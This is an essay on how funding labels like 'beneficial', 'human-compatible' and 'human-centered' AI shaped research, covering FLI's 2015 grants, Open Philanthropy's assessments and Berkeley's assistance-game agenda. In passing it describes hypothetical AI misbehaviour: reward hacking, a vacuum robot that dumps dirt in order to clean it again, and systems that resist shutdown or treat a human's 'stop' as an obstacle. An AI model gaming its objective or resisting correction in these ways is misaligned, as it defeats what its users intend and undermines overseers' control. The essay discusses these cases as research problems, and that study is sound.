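# How the labels "beneficial", "human-compatible" and "human-centered" AI shaped research and funding

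## What the labels are and how a label can steer research

Since 2015, universities, charities and governments have paid for a good deal of artificial intelligence research under names that state its purpose but not its method, such as "beneficial AI" and "human-centered AI". A label here means the phrase under which an institute, a conference or a grant call (a funder's public invitation to propose research on a stated theme) presents its work. Whether these labels are synonyms matters because each came with money and jobs, and it is not obvious that each came with its own technical problem.

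They appeared in roughly this order:

- Beneficial AI (2015): the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, used the phrase for its conferences and its first AI grants.
- Human-compatible AI (2016): the computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues chose the name for a research center at the University of California, Berkeley.
- Human-centered AI (2018 onward): Stanford University gave the name to a large institute, and researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, applied it to their own work.
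- Human-centric AI and trustworthy AI (2018 onward): European Union institutions used the pair in policy papers and then in calls for research proposals.

The years mark when each phrase became prominent as the name of an AI programme, but the ideas can be older. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (Wang, Cooper and Eby, 2024) dates human-centered technology to the 1980s, when designers reacted against an approach that put the machine first.

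### Alignment, safety and ethics

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value, and the research on it. The problem is hard because a designer usually has to give the system a measurable target, which rarely captures everything the designer wants. For example, a video recommender rewarded for minutes watched may learn to recommend videos that viewers later regret watching.

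AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI failures, and it has historically emphasized advanced systems and loss of control. AI ethics is research on the fairness, accountability and social effects of AI systems in use.

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics both say they work on alignment, but they mean different things by it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more capable than people could be catastrophic. The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned such worries into a technical agenda of five problems. These included reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system whose work people cannot fully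 check. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. In Roytburg and Miller's account, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control and look for badly specified objectives, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose interests the objective represented.

If a bank used a model to approve loans, a safety researcher might test whether the model relies on a proxy for creditworthiness that would fail in a recession. An ethics researcher might ask why it rejects so many applicants from two districts and who they can appeal to. Either researcher could reasonably call the model misaligned.

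The contrast is too simple to describe individual researchers, and Roytburg and Miller point to overlaps, such as a common interest in understanding how opaque models work. Still, the two groups seldom write papers together, and they continue to argue over resources. Critics on the ethics side argue that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from harms happening now. The other side complains that demands for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to build into a training pipeline. A phrase like "human-centered" doesn't commit anyone to either side, which is probably part of its appeal to funders.

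### Four effects on research

Suppose a foundation announces a $50 million programme in "gentle robotics". This example can show four things a label might do.

*Selection* means that the funder pays for work that would not otherwise happen. For example, an engineer has wanted for years to measure how hard a robot arm can press on a frail wrist before the wrist bruises, but no agency would pay for it. The engineer can now make the measurements because the foundation funds them through its call.

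*Relabelling* means giving a new name to work that researchers would have done anyway, usually to fit a funder's theme. For example, a group that has published on grip control for ten years might change "compliant" to "gentle" in its abstract, win a grant and continue the same research.

*Recruitment* works by making a topic respectable. A control theorist might privately think that robots injuring patients is a real problem, although her colleagues have always treated it as a subject for films. If the foundation then holds a conference with several famous engineers on the programme, she may give the topic to a doctoral student, even if she never applies for the foundation's money.

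*Exclusion* means the name rules questions out. A sociologist proposes to study whether care homes should buy the robots at all. The reviewers find this interesting but off topic, because the call is about how a robot touches people.

Selection and relabelling are hard to tell apart from outside, because both result in a grant with "gentle" in the title. They differ in what the grantee would have done without the money, which nobody observes directly. Some of the more useful evidence comes from medicine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how far scientists will change direction in return for targeted funding. Moving a scientist even to marginally different topics took a substantial amount of money. *Nudging science in new directions*, the American Economic Association's summary of the study, adds that scientists respond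 far more to funding calls close to their current work.

So a sensible first guess is that most applicants to any themed grant call were already working on something close to its topic. The call can still be worthwhile, because Myers also estimated that targeted grants attract scientists who are more productive, which may more than cover the extra cost. These figures might not apply to AI, because a biomedical laboratory has animals, equipment and ethics approvals tied to its topic, whereas a machine learning group can often change topics with the computers it already has.

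### Boundary work, boundary objects and umbrella terms

Sociologists of science have studied how a definition can decide who gets resources. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) noted that funders and journal editors routinely distinguished science from non-science, even though philosophers had failed to agree on what separates them. He used the term "boundary work" for the way scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to set it apart from a rival.

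His example of the method is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and public lecturer who wanted more support for research. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when arguing against the clergy, but as pure and theoretical when arguing against engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs seemed to owe little to scientists. Gieryn does not call this bad faith, because both descriptions are true. Similarly, somebody who calls an AI project "beneficial" or "human-centered" is usually choosing among several true descriptions, and the choice can still serve an interest.

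Gieryn expected boundary work in three situations: when a profession wants to expand into another's territory, when it wants to keep authority and resources to itself, and when it wants to protect its autonomy by placing blame elsewhere. The fight over phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull, illustrates the second. Edinburgh University refused the phrenologist George Combe its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a phrenological section. Physiological psychologists later absorbed some phrenological ideas but never admitted Combe to their field. Gieryn thought the same rhetoric would be useful to specialties within science. In AI, boundary work covers researchers' efforts to define which questions and people belong to their field.

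Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, examined how people who disagree manage to work together. They studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, researched how species form and depended on amateur collectors, hired field hands, university administrators and a wealthy patron, Annie Alexander. These people did not share his theoretical interests, but they could still work with him because they shared boundary objects, which are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and robust enough to remain recognisably the same thing to everyone. Examples included species of mammals and the terrain of California. A collector could prize a specimen as a piece of western wildlife while Grinnell used it as data on evolution.

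Star and Griesemer credited the museum's success to both boundary objects and standardised methods. Grinnell wrote exacting rules for collecting and recording specimens so that theorists could use amateurs' work. Different groups can adapt a phrase such as "trustworthy AI" to their own needs, but the phrase doesn't provide shared methods like Grinnell's.

The AI labels most closely resemble umbrella terms, broad phrases that let different research programmes share money and legitimacy without sharing a method. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) describes how such terms come about. Scientists seeking funding adjust their proposals to the political agenda, somewhat in content and "definitely in terms of terminology". Officials need to fund research they can justify to the public. When both sides settle on the same name, institutes,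 journals and budget lines follow, along with arguments over who belongs. Later, officials who have funded research in the name of a public goal can start to demand that it serve that goal.

### What happened with nanotechnology

Rip and Voß's main example is nanotechnology, the study and engineering of structures measured in billionths of a meter. In the 1990s, many scientists in the field saw no need for the word and were content to do materials science or supramolecular chemistry. In early 2000, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. More institutes put "nano" in their names, as some had already begun to do, new journals appeared, and other governments joined a funding race. *Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005) puts the American initiative's budget at $270 million at the start and $961 million by 2004. National Science Foundation grants with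 "nano" in the title rose from the low tens around 1990 to almost 600 in 2003.

Some of that was certainly relabelling, because scientists admitted it. In *Toxicology as a nanoscience?*, a toxicologist at a German university says that an application is much more likely to be funded if it uses "nano" instead of "ultrafine", the older word for very small particles. A colleague at a research center calls the prefix a fashion and a proposal strategy. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s, complained in the news article *nano a gigantic label* (2003) that the word had become "little more than a marketing term" for work that was decades old. Drexler had a stake in saying so, since the new programme excluded his own ideas.

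Some of nanotechnology's growth was relabelling, but how much is unknown. Arora, Youtie and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the development of a common scientific lexicon in nanotechnology*, found that under 10% of nanotechnology papers used a nano-prefixed term in the early 1990s and nearly 80% did by 2010. Mass relabelling could produce that rise, but so could a maturing field settling on a common vocabulary. Arora and colleagues grant that their results cannot fully separate the two, though they see real scientific underpinnings to the change. Bennett and Sarewitz similarly conclude that opportunism "almost certainly" explains part of the growth, and that new instruments that let researchers see and move single atoms explain another part. In *Hedging Your Bets*, Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley compared executives' use of the label with what their firms could technically do, and found that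 capability alone did not explain who used it.

Nanotechnology showed the other effects too. Scholars of science and society said almost nothing about it until about 2001, when federal money appeared for studying its social implications. This looks like selection, though on a small scale, since the money came to about $10 million over four years, out of some $2.7 billion of federal spending on the initiative. Recruitment was large enough to cause trouble. Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, followed the field from the early 1980s to 2005 and found that futurists and government officials first broadened its definition to bring in resources. The resources attracted scientists, entrepreneurs and service firms who claimed membership, and the founding groups then narrowed the definition to police those claims.

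Drexler was excluded. He had proposed "molecular manufacturing", in which tiny machines would assemble products molecule by molecule, and his conferences had inspired the chemist Richard Smalley, who later became a leader of the mainstream field. After the initiative began, its supporters started calling molecular manufacturing science fiction, and Smalley argued publicly that it could not work.

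Pressure for relevance came later in the 2000s. In the Netherlands, according to Rip and Voß, a publicly funded consortium at first offered basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to tie much of its research to energy, water, health and food, and faced political pressure to spend 15% of its budget on work related to the risks of nanotechnology. By then the term, which had mostly given scientists freedom, was influencing what they studied.

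### Telling a technical difference from branding

Three questions help to separate a label that names distinct research from one that renames existing research.

One test of a label is whether it implies its own problem. A researcher should be able to state that problem in a sentence or two, and people who don't use the label should not already be working on it under another name. "Make robots gentle" fails this test if every grip-control engineer is already trying to do that.

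The research programme should imply its own method, so that anyone who joins has to work differently, for example by building a new kind of model, running a new experiment or gathering data in a new way.

If a label implies its own test of success, two people working under it should be able to compare two systems and agree on which better meets its standard, and it should be possible for a project to fail. One of the definitions of human-centered AI that Wang and colleagues collect requires awareness that algorithms belong to a larger system that includes people, and it is hard to see how a project would fail that test.

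A label that fails all three questions can still influence funding, because the people who allocate money are often not choosing between methods. A minister, a university president or a donor has to defend a budget to others who cannot judge the methods either, and a phrase that names a public good is enough for that. Vagueness also helps, because it lets a roboticist, a lawyer and a philosopher sign the same proposal, and making the label more precise would drive some supporters away. Once money is available under a label, applicants have a reason to adopt the label, which makes it look more established to the next funder.

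Money spent under an empty phrase can still fund new work. The imaginary foundation's engineer got her bruise measurements even though "gentle robotics" meant little. A clear technical programme can also be excluded. Molecular manufacturing had its own problem to solve and an obvious test, which was to build a working assembler, but the field that took over Drexler's word "nanotechnology" left it out.

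## "Beneficial AI": the Future of Life Institute's conferences and grants

"Beneficial AI" was the first of these labels to bring researchers money. MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and several others started the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and ran it almost entirely as volunteers. By July 2015 they had held a conference, published an open letter that thousands of people signed, and chosen 37 projects to share about $7 million.

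### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The conference took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. Tallinn paid for it, 79 people took part, and the organizers kept journalists out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes a program with three-hour sessions on economics, on law and ethics, on the prospects for human-level AI, and on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that a machine able to improve itself could quickly become far more intelligent than people. Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky sat on its panel. The organizing committee included Stuart Russell, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and research leaders from Google and Microsoft.

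The organizers titled the meeting "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The word "beneficial" became prominent in the open letter that followed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the words "risk", "safety" or "superintelligence", and mentions only "potential pitfalls". More than 8,000 people signed it, including Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had pioneered deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), as well as Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

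A longer document listed the research that the signatories had in mind. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, begin with topics such as unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. They then set out four problems for computer scientists:

- Verification: proving that a system meets its formal specification.
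- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't also do things nobody wants.
- Security: preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control: letting people correct the system after it has started running.

Verification can succeed while validity fails. For example, if a robot vacuum cleaner's specification is to clean up as much dirt as possible, it can fully meet that specification by repeatedly dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

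The long-term part of the document applies the same four headings to machines that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Its topics include inferring people's preferences from their behavior, verifying a system that rewrites itself, and designing "corrigible" systems, which don't try to stop people from shutting them down or changing them. Russell and colleagues argue that a non-negligible chance of such machines is enough to justify a modest investment, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

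The label "beneficial" covered several technical problems rather than one distinct problem. Engineers had worked on verification and computer security for decades, but hardly anyone worked on the long-term topics. *An Astounding Year* (2015), by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded), puts the number of people working full-time on AI alignment in mid-2014 at fewer than five. The label also gave researchers no test of success. Russell and colleagues wrote that nobody can prove that a system which satisfies its specification is beneficial, because "beneficial" has no formal definition.

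### What the wording replaced, and why academics accepted it

People who worried about very capable machines had previously talked about "AI risk" or "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for a powerful AI whose goals are good for people. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI turned to "Friendly AI math research" in 2013. Tegmark had also used the term in the title of a workshop paper that the priorities document cites. On the Puerto Rico program, it appears only under the intelligence explosion session, in a question about whether friendly AI was possible.

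The older term, "friendly AI" (FAI), survived among people who already liked it. *Beneficial Smarter-than-human Intelligence* (Fallenstein, 2015) presented MIRI's concerns to a meeting of physicists in March 2015. Three months later, in *I am Nate Soares AMA*, MIRI's new director Soares took questions from an online forum of sympathetic readers and named "FAI" as the advance he hoped for within five years. Two occasions don't establish a pattern, but Tyndall had also described the same science differently to different audiences.

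One advantage of the label "beneficial" was that AI researchers could endorse it without seeming to attack AI. Critics had called the research agenda "anti-AI", which Russell and colleagues "vigorously" rejected. They presented the work as a natural expansion of a field that had so far developed techniques without regard to their purpose. Daniel Dewey, who helped to run the grants, made a similar point to a reporter with a comparison to a nuclear power plant, where some engineers make the reactor more efficient and others make sure that it doesn't blow up (Vanian, 2015, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*).

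The breadth of the label also let researchers explore AI safety without admitting their interest in it. The fullest account is Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who attended the institute's second conference that year. One well-received talk, about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety, included a story about a postdoc who hid his interest in the subject from his professor, and later learned that the professor had been hiding the same interest from everyone else. Alexander thought the mixed program gave researchers an excuse to attend, because they could tell their friends they were going to hear about automation and biased algorithms, and then sit through an afternoon on superintelligence. He also thought the conference made everyone there appear to support alignment research, whether or not they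 did.

Soares had a similar experience in Puerto Rico. He wrote for MIRI that he arrived expecting to answer objections to the idea that superintelligent machines were dangerous, but found a consensus quickly forming that the field had hard problems ahead.

This is reasonably good evidence of recruitment, but weaker evidence that the wording was responsible. Soares and Alexander both wanted the effort to succeed, and other events may also have drawn people in. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, famous people were talking about it, and funding soon became available.

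### The grant call and its reviewers

Musk announced the money in mid-January. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes him as saying that he was committing $10 million to keep AI "beneficial for humanity" because leading researchers had declared AI safety important. The letter he was responding to had not used the word "safety", but he evidently took "safe" and "beneficial" to mean the same thing.

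The institute then invited proposals for a first round of about $6 million in grants. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) excluded research aimed at making AI more capable. It gave priority to work that would keep AI robust and beneficial even if AI became far more powerful, including work on near-term problems that might be first steps toward that goal. The institute also wanted projects that agencies such as the National Science Foundation would generally not fund, which in effect meant selecting different research rather than relabelling research that would have been funded anyway.

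The organizers expected some researchers to relabel existing work. The Future of Life Institute's *An International Request for Proposals*, a list of frequently asked questions, includes one from an imaginary researcher who might "repackage" a mainstream AI project to suit the call. The institute replied that this was "fishing for money", that it would refuse such proposals, and that it would not renew the grant if it funded one by mistake. Finalists also had to explain how their project fitted into their present research, which gave reviewers some means of checking for relabelling.

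The review had two stages. Applicants sent a summary of a few hundred words by March 1, and a panel invited the more promising ones to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages by mid-May. Outside experts reviewed these confidentially, and a panel met in late June to rank them and adjust budgets. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 16 reviewers took part, and some 300 researchers asked for a total of $105 million, about 15 times the amount available. Roughly one applicant in eight won a grant.

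Much of what is known about the process comes from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the largest early philanthropic funder of AI safety. It contributed $1,186,000 after deciding that Musk's $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. In its account of that decision, it praised the panel's choices but described several problems with the process.

The pressure on budgets was probably the most consequential problem. The call had advertised project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000. But after the first stage, the institute followed reviewers' advice and told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing because a small grant might not justify the effort of a long application. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between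 the two rounds. Open Philanthropy never asked those applicants why, but it guessed that small budgets may have driven them away, and that this may partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners.

The list of awards fits that description. Only one of the 37 titles mentions a deep network. That project, at Georgia Tech, received $121,642 to study how to predict when such a network will be wrong. Deep learning was already the most active area of AI, and almost every system that alignment researchers now study depends on it. Researchers with well-funded deep learning laboratories had little reason to write a 15-page application for a $90,000 grant.

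Musk's donation also required the institute to spend $2 million in each of three years. Applicants usually asked for equal yearly amounts, so every one-year or two-year project would have left some of the later money unspent. Open Philanthropy's contribution had no such restriction and could pay for the shorter projects. Open Philanthropy's staff also persuaded some applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

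### What the awards paid for

These are some of the 37 awards, with the amounts from the annual report:

| Subject | Recipient | Award |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy center | Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 |
| Value learning | Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 |
| Value learning | Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,212 |
| Aligning superintelligence | Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 |
| Explaining AI decisions | Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 |
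| Human control of weapons | Heather Roff, Denver | $136,918 |
| Economic transition | Michael Webb, Stanford | $76,318 |
| Human oversight | Paul Christiano, Berkeley | $50,000 |

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from their behavior or feedback. Russell received the largest of the ordinary project grants and went on to found the Berkeley center for human-compatible AI. Christiano proposed a system that would act as its human operator would want if consulted, without consulting the operator every time. He later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI.

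Bostrom's center received more than a fifth of the money. The median award was $125,000 for up to three years of work, and 12 of the 37 awards were below $100,000. The individual awards add up to $6.7 million, although the institute has given the total as both $7.1 million and $6.5 million. If AI researchers resemble the medical scientists in Myers's study, who needed substantial sums to change direction even slightly, grants of this size would mostly have attracted people whose work was already close to the theme.

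The winners also used different methods. According to the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a project from Cambridge aimed to build software agents that use formal proofs to decide whether to modify themselves. Researchers at IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, won nearly $200,000 for a project whose summary they used to dismiss proof-based methods as paradoxical and unrealistic. They wanted to let a system gain experience gradually and test whether it kept to its constraints. The institute could reasonably fund both projects, since nobody knew which approach would work, but a researcher could not have learned from the word "beneficial" which one to pursue.

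Long Ouyang's project shows how hard relabelling is to detect. Ouyang, of Theiss Research, received $99,750 to improve program synthesis, in which a user gives a few examples and the computer writes a program that fits them. Existing tools took the examples too literally, so a user who wanted words beginning with "a" might get a program that only returned "a". Ouyang proposed to borrow from linguistics a model of how people choose examples in order to communicate, so that the tool could work out what the user meant. The summary accurately presents this as research on validity, since the aim is a computer that does what people want. However, it would also be a good programming languages project without any mention of beneficial AI.

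None of the program's grant titles mentions fairness, bias or discrimination. The short-term topics in the priorities document don't include biased algorithms either, although they mention that automation could widen gaps of race, class and gender. The omission may reflect the call's priority for advanced AI. It is also possible that few people who studied bias applied, but outsiders can't check this because rejected proposals are confidential.

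### Open Philanthropy's retrospective

About a year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy published an unusually candid assessment of them. The assessment was not independent, however. It relies on the judgments of Dewey, who had helped administer the grants before joining Open Philanthropy, and the institute's staff reviewed the text before publication.

Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to go on to the second round, and 10 did. Of those, four won grants, the panel rejected four, and two either failed or withdrew. The projects' budgets averaged around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

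The institute also reported 43 peer-reviewed papers, just over one for each of the 37 grants, and 87 workshops, including some that grantees only took part in. These figures measure activity more than results. Open Philanthropy used them as a rough indication of how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety.

On whether the money changed what people worked on, it offered only judgments, and it said it had low confidence in many of them because it hadn't evaluated the projects in depth:

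- Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the program.
- Six concerned policy and strategy. At least some of these would probably have gone ahead anyway, and Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded any of them.
- Eight went to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Open Philanthropy thought it somewhat likely that they would have done similar work regardless.
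- Two went to the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and to its summer program. Open Philanthropy later supported both directly.

These groups account for at most 29 of the 37 awards. An explicit claim of selection covers only the nine promising projects, about a quarter of the total. Up to 14 of the funded projects might have gone ahead in some form without the program. An organization like MIRI already worked on AI safety and had no need to relabel its work. In such cases the label brought more money to existing work under its existing description.

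Open Philanthropy raised relabelling separately in its lessons, writing that it had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but continue research the applicants would have done anyway. It did not name or count these proposals, and it avoided discussing most projects individually so as not to damage reputations. The remark is still some evidence that the warning about fishing for money did not entirely work, because Open Philanthropy had seen all the proposals and had no obvious reason to disparage a program it had funded. It is not known how much of the $7 million went to such projects.

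It was similarly unsure how much difference its contribution had made. In 2015 it had thought the program very unlikely to fund the extra proposals without its money. By the time of the retrospective, it thought that about eight projects would have missed the funding cutoff without that money, but that the institute might have funded some of them anyway by reducing other grants. Six of the eight seemed to have gone fairly well.

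### From the open letter to government agencies

On August 28, 2015, less than two months after the awards, the National Science Foundation's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) invited proposals on how self-monitoring AI systems can measure their own uncertainty, diagnose their faults, repair themselves and change their behavior when they are not behaving as expected. These topics are close to the institute's agenda. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American AI society, had just won one of the institute's grants to study how a learning system can recognize a situation it can't handle.

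There is decent evidence of a connection. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell argued for including language similar to that of the institute's grant call. Open Philanthropy understood that Hector Munoz-Avila, an official at the foundation, had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, but it was not sure the grants themselves played a part. Munoz-Avila is one of the two contacts named in the foundation's letter. In July, before the foundation's letter came out, Soares wrote that talks with the foundation were under way about covering some of the open letter's concerns.

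The effect was limited, however. The foundation said this was "neither a special competition nor a new program", and proposals had to compete for the same budget as all the others in the existing Robust Intelligence program. Of the institute's two adjectives, the letter included "robust" but not "beneficial". "Robust" was already in the program's name, and engineers can test for robustness, for example by checking whether a system notices its own errors.

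The suggested link to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is much weaker. Open Philanthropy believed that DARPA's program on explainable AI "may be related" to the interest and press coverage around the grants, but said it had no specific information about a causal connection. Any military that planned to use a model had an obvious need for explanations of the model's decisions, so the program could easily have started without the institute.

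### Asilomar, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI

The institute put the label in the title of its next conference, held in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic engineering. The institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) calls Asilomar the "second Beneficial AI Conference", which retroactively makes the Puerto Rico conference the first.

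Before the conference, the grantees spent two days presenting their results, including a session on value learning. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) reproduces the main program, which was broader than the one in Puerto Rico. Kate Crawford, a prominent critic of the social effects of AI, joined a panel on law with Sam Altman of OpenAI, and the head of the American Civil Liberties Union joined one on policy. The label could now bring some AI ethics researchers together with people who worried about superintelligence, even though the grants had funded little work on the ethics researchers' subjects.

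The conference produced 23 principles, on research, ethics and longer-term issues. The first is that the goal of AI research should be "beneficial intelligence" instead of "undirected intelligence". Alexander, who joined the debate over the drafts, described most of them in Slate Star Codex as "generic platitudes", such as the belief that everyone should share in the benefits of AI. Even so, his girlfriend told him that people at other tables did "everything short of come to blows". Hibbard (2017) argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* that the principles required too little transparency. The two on the subject covered only AI systems that cause harm and AI used in judicial decisions, while other principles predicted that AI would transform life on Earth.

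By then large companies had adopted similar wording. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society, a nonprofit for discussing good practice. Its first two chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, had both helped organize the Puerto Rico conference. The Partnership interpreted benefit mainly in terms of AI's effects on society. It supported a call for exploratory research with the National Science Foundation, which asked in its *Dear Colleague Letter* (2018) for work on the "social challenges arising from AI technology".

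OpenAI moved further from the institute's original meaning by making the development of more capable AI part of how it would benefit people. The institute's grant call had excluded such research. OpenAI's founders, who included Musk, announced it in December 2015 with the goal of advancing AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Its 2018 charter defined its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". Musk and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, had both attended the Puerto Rico conference, so they knew the institute's language, but the aim of benefiting humanity is too common to show that they took it from there.

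### The label by 2026

Researchers continued to use the 2015 agenda for some time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long research agenda on preventing human extinction, says that many of its directions can be seen as approaches to the 2015 priorities. Tegmark used the label for the narrower concern behind it. In *Life 3.0*, he compares people facing a superintelligence to ants whose hill stands where someone wants to build a dam, and writes that the "beneficial-AI movement" wants to keep humanity out of that position. In 2019 the institute held another conference in Puerto Rico, on "Beneficial AGI" (Gronlund 2019, *Beneficial AGI 2019*).

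The institute later largely stopped using "beneficial" as its main label. Its website now lists the 2015 awards as the "AI Safety Grant Program". In 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It followed this with a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" in March 2026. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, argued at a January 2026 meeting in New Orleans for keeping AI "fundamentally human-centered" instead of pursuing artificial general intelligence.

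The label "beneficial" had become awkward for an organization with that message. Its great advantage in 2015 was that the heads of AI laboratories could endorse it, and a decade later companies racing to build general AI could still use it to describe their work.

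## "Human-compatible AI": the Berkeley center and assistance games

Stuart Russell's 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute could pay for only a few students. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for him to open the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Unlike "beneficial", the new label came with a specific proposal that a machine built to satisfy people's preferences should start out unsure what those preferences are.

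### The money behind the center

Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* explains the grant mainly as a way to build a field. The funder expected a center to help curious researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps choose it as a career, and to let researchers already committed to the subject spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would establish the work as a normal part of machine learning. Its early research suggested that successful philanthropic efforts to build other fields had often included new academic centers. Open Philanthropy also knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused as Russell on the risks it cared about.

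These reasons are about recruitment and respectability, and none depends on a particular method. The grant page's list of possible research topics includes learning values from text and video, handling vaguely defined terms such as "health", and allowing for human inconsistency. It doesn't mention the idea that later defined the center, "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", which researchers now usually call an assistance game. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016), the Future of Life Institute's announcement, cited a new paper on that idea as an example of the center's research.

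The center is a fairly clear case of selection. Besides the Future of Life Institute grant, Russell had about $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of this money was already committed or soon would be. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was strong and the decision was months away. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center without substantial new money, and it knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. However, his research on value learning had started earlier and would presumably have continued on a smaller scale without the center.

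Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. The grant averaged only $1.1 million a year, so the center would have to raise almost as much elsewhere to reach $2 million. Russell thought it could eventually use about $7 million a year.

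In January 2021 the funder renewed its support at more than twice the yearly rate. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* puts the renewal at $11,955,246 over five years, to expand the center's research and student training. Another grant came in November 2019. Open Philanthropy also recommended $17,000 for a publicity firm, Press Shop, to promote Russell's book *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Though tiny next to the other grants, this is a rare example of a funder paying directly to spread the ideas behind a label.

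### Three principles and a game

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model": people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell argues that this will become untenable in real-world applications, because it is so difficult to specify objectives completely and correctly. *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles instead:

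1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

The second principle is the unusual one. A household robot that is unsure whether its owner wants the table cleared would take a shout of "stop!" as evidence that it may be about to throw away something the owner wants to keep, while a robot that is certain would treat the shout only as an obstacle to clearing the table.

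An assistance game expresses these principles mathematically. A human (H) and a machine (M) act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, give a full definition. In slightly simplified notation, its parts are:

- *s*, the state of the world at a given step, with *s*₁ as the first state.
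- *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴹ, the actions that the human and the machine take at that step.
- θ (theta), the reward parameter, which encodes what the human wants. The human knows it and the machine doesn't.
- *r*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴹ; θ), the reward that both players receive for those actions in that state, given θ.
- *p*(*s*₁, θ), the probability of each combination of first state and reward parameter. This supplies the machine's prior, meaning its beliefs before it has observed anything.
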